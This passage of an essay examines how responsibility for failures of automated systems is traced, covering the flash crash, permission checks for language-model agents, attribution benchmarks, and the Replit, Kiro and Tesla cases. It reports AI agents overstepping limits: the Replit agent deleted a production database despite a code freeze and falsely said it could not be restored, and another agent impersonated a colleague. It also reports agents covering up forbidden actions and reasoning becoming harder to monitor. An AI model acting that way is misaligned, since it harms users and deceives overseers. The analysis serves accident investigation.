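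Perrow also argued that safety devices themselves add complexity, which applies directly to safety layers. Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so an analyst can easily find both after an accident. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why investigators may find no single decisive failure than for predicting which systems will have accidents.

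The accidents Perrow describes still begin with failed parts, such as the valve. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen without any failed part. She treats safety as a control problem. Software, operators, managers and regulators each have to keep some process within limits, and an accident happens when their combined control is inadequate.

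One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted their sensors while unfolding, producing a brief false touchdown signal. The software stored that signal and later shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 m above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as designed. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not specify that it should ignore them.

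Investigators using Leveson's method would ask what each controller was supposed to prevent, what information it had and why its action seemed right at the time. They would then ask the same about the people who wrote the requirements. This is a good way to find repairs but is less useful for dividing responsibility, because an investigator who already knows the outcome can nearly always find some control that would have prevented it. Leveson accepts this limit because she wants investigations to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

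### When every part kept its contract

Contracts have the same limit. Gössler and Aştefănoaei's method relies on a proof that the whole system is safe if every component keeps its contract. Without that proof, every component can get the verdict ACTIVE while the system does harm, and the method then finds no component at fault.

A defender of contracts can reply that the list was incomplete. In the blended-steering example, both controllers had to choose a path around the obstacle, but no contract required them to choose the same side. Engineers can add that requirement, and if a controller breaks it, the method will identify that controller.

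This works for the next accident, but it does not settle who was at fault for the last one, because nobody broke a requirement that did not yet exist. Fault then depends on whether somebody should have written the requirement. For a car, that is normally the job of the manufacturer, which chose the parts and had to show that they were safe together, but some systems have no manufacturer. Similarly, Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system.

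### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Most of the trading was automated, the exchanges had written rules, and computers logged every order. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to publish a joint explanation.

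Their report begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program followed a simple rule to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

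Under the program's rule, this trading counted as volume. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program's sales would rise from 900 a minute to 1,800, even if no new long-term buyer had appeared. The rule worked as written, but it treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

Fixed safeguards then had opposite effects in different markets. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover. In the market for individual shares, many firms' own limits stopped their software when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers and sellers. Some orders could then trade only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

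Later accounts disagreed about what mattered most:

- The exchange pointed out that the fund's sales had made up less than a tenth of the volume while its program ran.
- The economists Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined the trading records and found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. This suggests that they did not set off the crash, although their usual behaviour could still have made it worse.
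- The economists Menkveld and Yueshen emphasised a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line.
- In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. But he had switched off his main spoofing program about five minutes before futures prices reached their lowest point.

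Some of these explanations can be true together, because an event can have many but-for causes. To compare them, investigators would have to know how thousands of traders and programs would have behaved if the fund had sold more slowly or Sarao had stayed out of the market. The records show only what they did that day. An earlier sale of similar size took more than five hours and caused no crash. This suggests that speed mattered, but traders in May 2010 were also unusually nervous about Greek government debt.

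The missing-requirement reply fits part of this case. On 6 May, no rule stopped the fund from selling without regard to price or required the other firms to keep trading. Within weeks, the SEC had approved trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply, and a trader who ignored such a pause today would clearly be breaking a rule.

### Harms visible only in statistics

In the flash crash, everyone could agree that something had gone wrong at a particular moment, but some harms appear only when somebody adds up many ordinary events.

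Suppose a software update makes a fleet of cars slightly slower to brake for pedestrians, and deaths rise from 100 to 120 over the same distance driven. If the update prevented no deaths and everything else stayed the same, it caused 20 of the 120. Without further evidence about each crash, the chance that it caused any particular death is one in six. A court that asks whether the update "more likely than not" caused a death would reject all 120 claims, including the 20 that were justified.

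Even the rise could be due to chance. When events are rare and independent, two counts of this size typically differ by about 15 by chance alone, and an increase of 20 is only slightly larger. The company might need several times as much driving before it could confidently attribute any deaths to the update.

Replay could make some of these harms traceable. If investigators ran the old software on the recorded inputs from each crash, they might find some crashes in which the old software would have braked in time. In others, the result would depend on how the pedestrian reacted or on random sensor variation, so they could show only that the old software would have made survival more likely.

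A safety layer might not detect the problem, because it checks one action at a time. Each late response might fall within the layer's limits, which do not cover how often such responses end in a death.

However, a harm that is visible only in statistics can still have a clear cause in the design. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and applied the same cut-offs to everyone. Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients because less was spent on their care, so the software underestimated how much care they needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A single patient's file would have shown an accurate cost prediction and a correctly applied rule.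 The cause became clear only when the researchers compared thousands of files and asked why the designers had chosen cost as the target.

### What a better layer or record could change

| Problem | What could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | A separate type of sensor for the layer, and saved raw data from both | Conditions that defeat both sensors, such as heavy snow |
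| Masking | Proposals and corrections kept from ordinary drives and compared between software versions | Deciding whether the network or its surroundings changed |
| Co-adaptation | Simulated tests without the layer, and a saved copy of the layer used in training | Explaining why one random seed produced dependence and another did not |
| Switching | A minimum dwell time, and a log of every switch and both commands | Patterns of switching that nobody has analysed |
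| Emergent failures | Requirements for the whole system, and records that share one clock | Interactions that nobody foresaw, and disputes over who should have |
| Statistical harms | Monitoring across many decisions, and replays with the old and new software | Individual cases that depend on chance or on how people would have reacted |

Problems inside a single machine have the most practical remedies, because one company controls the parts and can run them again. But each remedy has a drawback. A second sensor adds its own faults, and a longer dwell time keeps the car under its less capable controller for longer. Perrow's argument about safety devices also applies to these additions.

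Better records help less with failures across a market or a fleet. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a combined record of share and option orders, partly because the flash crash had been so hard to reconstruct. Investigators can use such a record to find out much faster who sent which order and when, but they can't use it to establish how other traders would have responded if one of those orders had never arrived.

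## Do permission checks make failures of language-model agents easier to trace?

A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model decides what to do next and acts by sending requests to other software. Each request, or tool call, specifies an operation and its details, such as deleting a particular file. Companies that let agents work on live systems can put a fixed program, called a permission check, between the agent and its tools. The check compares each tool call with written rules, then allows it, refuses it or holds it until a person approves. It is the software counterpart of a safety layer, and its log is a boundary record.

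### One request to delete a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. Only the permission check holds the database password, so every deletion has to go through it. It applies four rules:

1. The agent may list and read any database.
2. The agent may delete a database labelled "test".
3. The agent may delete a database labelled "production" only after an engineer approves.
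4. The check refuses everything else.

| Time | Request | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | List all databases | 1 | Allowed: returned three names |
| 09:14:31 | Delete "orders" (production) | 3 | Held: an engineer refused at 09:20:10 |
| 09:21:05 | Delete "orders-copy" (test) | 2 | Allowed: deleted |

An hour later, the accounts team reports that its refund records are missing. The team had been keeping them in "orders-copy", and nobody had changed the label.

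The log records which agent acted, the second at which it acted and the rule that allowed the request. Because the check is ordinary code, an investigator can rerun it on the same request, label and rules and get the same decision. But the log does not show why the agent picked that database. The agent may have read a note saying the copy was obsolete, or it may have gone by the name alone. To find out, the investigator needs the messages and files the agent had received. Asking the agent afterwards only produces new text, which may not match what led to the request.

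### Permitted and still harmful

Like the layer at the wall, this check provides a guarantee. No database labelled "production" is deleted without an engineer's approval. If one were, the investigator would have only a few causes to check, such as a second route to the database, a coding error or a false approval. In this case the guarantee held, but the company still lost its refund records.

Distance and speed are enough to define a collision with a wall, but no such formula defines a harmful deletion, because the harm depends on what the data means to the people who use it and whether another copy exists. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe a hypothetical agent that has to keep a company's disks from filling up. It finds a backup folder named "active", takes the word to mean backups still being compiled, and empties the folder, deleting the only live restore points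 for the production database. The command was valid and the agent had permission to run it, so a standard check would have allowed it.

Engineers could add a rule against deleting the last restore point, but the check would need a reliable way to identify that restore point. He and Yu propose sending each risky request to a panel of different language models as well. In their tests on simulated infrastructure changes, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe requests, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel may prevent many accidents, but after a bad approval, investigators would have to explain several models' judgments as well as the agent's.

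Rules work better when the harm can be measured. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system for engineering and space operations in which a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits. Reviewers then audit the typed records and rule decisions instead of a language model's account of itself. A limit on how close two satellites may pass is measurable, much like the limit at the wall, but a rule such as "Do not delete anything important" is not.

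*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often written rules could catch agents' errors, based on 95 failed runs by teams of agents. A language model following a written protocol assessed the runs and concluded that runtime policy rules could have caught the error in 30 of them, but were the most direct remedy in only three. It concluded that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had overlooked could have caught the error in 70. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The runs were mostly question-answering tasks, and in 92 of them the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. Permission rules would probably catch more errors in a sample with more deletions and payments.

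Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another collection, in which a permission log would have helped only partly. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A log would have recorded exactly when the agent renamed the account, and a narrower permission would have blocked the change. But the agent would still have needed to find the right colleague, and its message to the wrong one broke no obvious access rule.

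### Finding the decisive step in a log

When a rule does not show what caused a failure, investigators have to search the agents' own records. The standard test of this is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

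In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. People found the task hard too. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on it, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Accuracy has since risen. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the step in 52.7%. The method maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and tries to work out which correction would have saved the run. Without this map, the same language model found the step in only 17.9% to 31.5% of runs using the three search methods from 2025.

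Part of the map is built by fixed rules that match each tool request to its result, and a permission log would record the same kind of link. Accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed the map, but the map also contains links that a model inferred, so the experiment does not show how much explicit requests help on their own.

The results are much better when researchers have planted the error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal signals as the model reads the log. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the steps by their wording. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step.

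| Method | Failures that arose naturally | Planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31.0% and 54.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | 27.0% to 45.4% | 91.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 27.1% | 90.9% |

Some of this gap comes from the length of the runs. In Duan and colleagues' data, runs with a planted error have about six candidate steps on average, while natural failures in the collection behind their 27.1% have about 27, so even a random guess is right more often on the planted ones. Planting an error can also leave evidence of where it is. In one group of 811 runs, Guo and colleagues found that a leftover record revealed the planted step in 636, and they removed the record before testing. An investigator of a real incident should expect accuracy closer to the figures in the natural column.

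The hardest natural failures in Who&When are 58 long runs by Magentic-One, a carefully designed team of agents. Guo and colleagues found the step that caused the failure in 31.0% of these runs, and Jin and colleagues found it in 33.3%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the step in 32.8% but the right agent in 74.1%.

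The experts' labels name only an agent and a step, so they cannot record a failure of the harness, the fixed program that runs the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the same 58 runs and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the coordinating one in 21 of the 25. Those labels may still be defensible, since an earlier mistake could have kept the run from finishing before the crash. But a plain text search was enough to find the crashes, which suggests that a fixed program's failure can be easy to identify once somebody considers it as a possible cause.

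These experiments measure how hard it is to attribute failures from a log alone, which is the difficulty a permission check would have to reduce. None of them compares the same agents with and without such a check.

*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, instead tests for causes by rerunning a failure, where it can, and varying the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. If this doesn't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. So a change in the instructions shortly before a failure is not enough to blame the instructions.

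### Audita: signed messages and graded responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a protected record with reruns of this kind. Each message between agents carries its author's digital signature, lists the earlier messages it responds to, and states its intended effect. The system seals the messages in batches, so anyone holding the seals can detect a later change or deletion.

After a harm, the analysis runs in four steps:

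1. Someone states the harm as a condition on the record, such as "a robot came too close to a worker".
2. Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the harm.
3. It applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause to the remaining commands and gives each participant a degree of responsibility. A required command that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can count as a cause too.
4. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

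The verdict treats causation and duty separately. For each participant, it lists which written duties applied, whether the participant broke them, and whether any breach made a difference. An agent can therefore be found to have helped cause the harm even if it followed every rule.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of models that solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, and an aggregator had a written duty to combine their answers in a set way. They measured each method's error as the distance between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. A language model that read the log and named one culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170, or 0.159 when it had no access to the correct answers. Without the written duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408.

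That last comparison is the best evidence here that explicit rules help attribution, but the scoring favours Audita. Du and Chen define true responsibility with the same causal definition and duties that Audita uses. By that standard, 138 of the 145 failures had a solver and the aggregator as joint causes, so a judge that could name only one cause was bound to score badly.

Two other results depend less on this choice. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never identified a culprit, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of a record, the analysis identified an innocent participant as the culprit in all 450 trials, but with signatures the forgeries did not change the result.

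Audita's guarantees assume that the agents and their surroundings can be rerun exactly, that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about as well as an ordinary language-model judge. Most of its advantage therefore comes from being able to intervene, which a better-written log would not make possible.

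Du and Chen also prove a limit on tests for misconduct that use only a record of what an agent received and did. Such a test is sound if it never blames an agent that kept its duties, and complete if it catches every wrong output that caused the harm. If an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake, no such test can be both. To be both, a test would have to work out the right answer to the agent's task.

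The emptied backup folder is an example. If the agent had checked the disk, read the folder's name and used a command it had permission to use, the permission log could show that it broke no rule, but not that emptying the folder was right, because that depends on what "active" meant. So a permission log is more reliable for showing that an agent broke no rule than for showing that it made a mistake.

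The choice of rules matters just as much. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the written standard of conduct, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes an agent's permissions therefore partly determines who is found culpable after a failure.

### Replaying a model that another company runs

A company can rerun its own permission check exactly if it has saved the rules and the state they applied to. It usually can't do the same with a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers.

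A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and many systems then choose partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the same request can produce different text. Servers process many customers' requests together to save time, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost tied, that difference can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

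Du and Chen got exact replays by using models whose weights they held and running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. A customer of a hosted model controls neither the weights nor the server load, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model before the investigation starts. The customer can only repeat the run many times and compare rates.

Suppose an agent deleted a database after reading a note that called it obsolete. Investigators replay the run 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent deletes the database in 14 of the replays with the note and 2 of those without it. The note seems to raise the chance of deletion by 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 to 84. This is strong evidence that such notes are dangerous. But because the agent sometimes deleted the database without the note, investigators cannot prove from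 the replays that it would have left the database alone in the original run if the note had been absent.

After an incident, investigators can exactly reproduce a permission check's decision to allow or block an action, but they may only be able to estimate how likely the model was to propose that action.

### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending failed in one of the company's two mainland China regions. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times later reported, citing four unnamed people, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem without human intervention. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to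 "delete and re-create the environment".

Amazon rejected this account and told CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to a repost of the Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". In its own statement, Amazon added that its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

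On one reading, the permission layer clarified the cause. Access settings are written down, so Amazon could compare what the engineer was able to do with what the company had intended, and fix the difference. The newspaper's sources support much of this. They said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon and the sources largely agree that the access controls were too loose, though they disagree about what to call the cause.

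On the other reading, the layer shifted blame away from Kiro. Broad permissions explain how a destructive change could go through, but not why Kiro would have proposed one. If the newspaper's account is right, and Kiro would have left the environment alone under a slightly different design, its proposal was as much a but-for cause as the settings. Calling the incident "user error" also blames the engineer, although somebody else may have granted the permissions or decided that an agent should inherit them. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on settings.

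According to The Decoder, Amazon's broader defence is that AI tools were involved by coincidence and that "any developer tool or manual action" could have caused the same problem. Even if an engineer could have caused the same interruption, investigators attributing this one would have to ask what an engineer with the same permissions would probably have done about the same fault. If most engineers would have chosen a smaller repair, the agent's involvement was not a coincidence.

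Amazon probably has the evidence that could settle this. A log of Kiro's requests would show what it proposed and whether anyone approved it, and Amazon could give Kiro the same fault repeatedly to see how often it chose to delete the environment. TechRadar reports that Amazon never published its internal report on the cause. The public evidence makes the explanation for how the change got through fairly convincing, but the conclusion "not AI" does not follow from that explanation.

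### Replit, July 2025

In an earlier incident, the user had forbidden changes, but no fixed program enforced the ban. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change without his permission. In July 2025 the agent still deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

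Lemkin posted his exchanges with the agent and complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He said Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without risking users' code.

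The basic facts were clear even without a permission layer, because Lemkin had a record of the conversation and Replit accepted his account of the deletion. Why the agent deleted the data was much less clear. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a model can produce such a sentence whether or not the sentence describes what happened inside the model. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. That error is a good reason not to treat the agent's other explanations as evidence.

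People blamed the agent for ignoring an instruction and Replit for letting it reach the production database. If the separation had already existed, it might have prevented the deletion. But if Lemkin had then given the agent access to production for some other task, and it had deleted the same records, Replit could have called the incident a user's access error, as Amazon did in its own case. The agent would have behaved no better, but the log would have recorded that Lemkin gave it permission.

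That is a reason to record more than the rule that allowed a request. If the log also includes who granted each permission, for what task, and what that person was told about the risk, investigators can distinguish a careless grant from a default that few users would have noticed. But two incidents can't show how permission layers usually affect blame. Replit apologised when answering a customer who had lost data, while Amazon blamed its settings when disputing a newspaper report about its own product. Those circumstances alone might explain why the companies responded differently.

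## Could records, interpretation tools or legal presumptions replace the layer?

Some of the firmest findings came from records, with no safety layer involved. A pedal log settled who was accelerating the Tesla in Katy, and Jason Lemkin's saved conversation showed what Replit's agent had told him. Perhaps good evidence matters more than architecture, and an end-to-end car with a good enough recorder would be as easy to investigate as a car with a layer. Investigators might get that evidence by rerunning the drive or reading the network's internal state. Lawmakers can also reduce the need for such evidence by letting injured people win compensation without a full explanation of the failure.

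### Replaying an end-to-end drive

A trained network is a fixed calculation. With the same weights, the same inputs and the same order of arithmetic, it gives the same output, however hard that output is to explain. Exact replay therefore takes a complete record but no understanding of the network. For an end-to-end car, the record has to contain:

- Inputs: the camera images exactly as the network received them, plus anything else it used, such as speed and route. A compressed copy of the video is a different input.
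- Model: the weights and software that were running, and the type of chip they ran on.
- Memory: whatever the network carried over from earlier images, or a recording that starts early enough to rebuild it.
- Random seeds: those for any random choices during the drive.
- Timing: which image each calculation used, and when each command reached the controls.
- Outputs: the commands themselves, so that investigators can check the replay against the original.

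Investigators can easily overlook timing when they replay a failure. If they replayed the wall crash that followed a missed check, but ran every check on schedule, the layer would brake in time and the replay would not reproduce the crash.

The record is also large. Suppose a car has six two-megapixel cameras, each taking ten images a second at three bytes per pixel. They would produce 360 megabytes a second, or about 11 gigabytes in the 30 seconds before a crash. A car could store that much and keep overwriting it as it drives. An hour of ordinary driving would take 1.3 terabytes, so keeping records of uneventful drives, which can reveal that a network is getting worse, would be expensive. A boundary record with ten numbers per check needs less than a kilobyte a second.

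Investigators can learn more from the larger record. A faithful replay shows every command the network issued, so they can rebuild the "proposed action" column of a boundary record after the crash. They can also erase Molly, the girl on the crossing, from the images and run the network again. If it issues the same commands, then its commands did not depend on her. Investigators could not establish that from a safety layer's log. A carmaker has the weights needed for these replays, unlike a company that rents a language model.

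But the replay is exact only while the car's actions stay the same. Suppose investigators want to know what would have happened if the car had braked at 6 m/s². The braking car would be 3 m behind the real one after one second and 12 m behind after two, so the recorded images would show the road from the wrong place. From then on, investigators would need a simulator, as they would with a layered car.

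Replay also won't show that the network's inputs were wrong. Given the same false distance readings, the network will make the same late decision again. Replay is very good evidence of what the network did, but it doesn't explain why, because the reason lies in the network's weights and training.

### The missing data in the Benavides case

A complete record is of little use to people who cannot get it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a couple standing by their parked truck. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

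The car had recorded the crash in what Tesla calls a collision snapshot. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to trace what happened to the snapshot. The car immediately uploaded it to Tesla's servers, and Tesla's system confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla later probably took "affirmative action to delete" the server copy too.

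About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive and said the data on it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data they asked for. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had long experience extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Within minutes of searching a copy of the computer's contents, he found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then said the snapshot had been on its servers all along and that it had simply failed to find it.

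The snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, then planning a path through the couple's truck. At a steady 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If the detected vehicle was the truck, braking at 6 m/s² from the first detection would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph, and braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car about 4 m short. The snapshot suggests that the software went wrong after it first detected the truck, but it does not show why the software then planned to drive through it.

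Both sides said the snapshot supported their case. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims may be true, because the driver's inattention and the software's path can each be a but-for cause.

The jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but made the company pay what the victims had spent on recovering it. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, Tesla's handling of the evidence counted against it, as Cruise's account of the San Francisco crash had counted against Cruise.

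In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending before the Eleventh Circuit.

The case supports the rival thesis in one respect, since the crucial evidence came from an ordinary recording that the lawyers could use without a verified safety layer. However, the recording was so informative partly because the 2019 software reported the objects it detected. An end-to-end model that doesn't produce detections would leave only images and a planned path. The victims also nearly went to trial without the data, and greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not recover such data from a similar crash today.

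### Reading the network's internal state

If investigators had the network and its inputs, they could try to read what it represented internally as well as what it did. Engineers already do part of this with probes, small programs trained to estimate things from the numbers inside a network, such as whether its output is about to be wrong.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether this inside access helps, using two driving models. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes from camera images, and it counted as failing when its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. VAD, an end-to-end planner, counted as failing when its planned path over three seconds was on average more than 2 metres from the path a human driver took.

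For each model, they compared a monitor that read the internal state with one that used only information available from outside the model. For LaneSegNet, this outside information was the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The scores below give the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

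| Failure | Internal state | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet's lanes are inaccurate | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD's path differs from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD's path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Outside information predicted failure better in all three rows, and adding the internal state did not clearly improve the predictions. The second row is slightly unfair because the researchers defined failure partly by the planned path. They added the third row for that reason, since the outside monitor had no map of the road's edge. On another test, which was whether VAD's path came within a metre of another road user, the two monitors scored almost the same, with 0.705 for the internal state and 0.703 for outside information.

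This modestly supports keeping a boundary record, because the car's state and planned path gave about as much warning as the internal numbers, or more. But the audit tested two models with fairly simple probes, and the cars never drove the planned paths. A better probe might find something these probes missed.

A monitor can also predict a failure without explaining it. Advani and colleagues tried to predict whether VAD's path would point more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. A monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 by recognising turns, where VAD made this error much more often. Among sharply curved paths, where the errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance. An investigator looking for an explanation in a high risk score would have learned only that the car was turning.

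Input attribution gets closer to a cause, because it changes the input and checks what the network does. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to three end-to-end planners that each use six cameras. Their method divides the images into small regions and looks for those that matter most to the planned path. Keeping only these regions should leave the path nearly unchanged, and removing them should change it a lot. This resembles the search for obstacles that were sufficient or necessary for a crash, but it looks for image regions rather than obstacles.

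They then measured how concentrated the important regions were, because a planner that relies on one small patch or a single camera might be easily misled. Three measures of concentration together predicted collisions with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for the number and layout of nearby objects. Their correlation with the size of the path error was weak, at about 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. The 10% of scenes with the highest predicted risk contained about 40% of the worst errors, four times as many as expected by chance.

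The calculation took about three minutes per sample for the fastest planner and 21 minutes for the slowest. That is too slow for a warning system in a moving car but fast enough for an accident investigation. Analysing ten moments before a crash would take three and a half hours with the slowest planner.

For Molly's crash, the resulting map might show that the planned path depended on a parked van and the lane markings, and hardly at all on her. No layer's log could supply that information about the network, but the map would still leave open whether the network had failed to detect her or had misjudged what she would do. The maps also depend on the method, so opposing experts in a court case could present different ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced their search with an older technique that hides random parts of the image, the collision score fell to 0.67, and for one planner a different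 measure became the best predictor.

Research on language models has moved towards this kind of investigation. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a network works, but it now gives priority to work that will help with safety soon (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is a growing need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication" after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

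Lindsey also gives a reason to doubt that better text logs will be enough for language-model agents. Investigators can read the reasoning these models often write out before they act, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. A complete transcript may therefore explain less about a future agent's decision than about a present one's. Investigators would then have more need of interpretation tools, but that wouldn't make the tools accurate enough to replace a fixed check whose decision anyone can rerun.

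### How EU law lets a claim succeed without a full explanation

Molly's family may not need to know what happened inside the network to get her care paid for. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

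The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this may mean compiling and sorting material instead of handing over documents as they exist, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is gigabytes of sensor data.

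If proof is still out of reach, the court presumes part of the case in these situations:

| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
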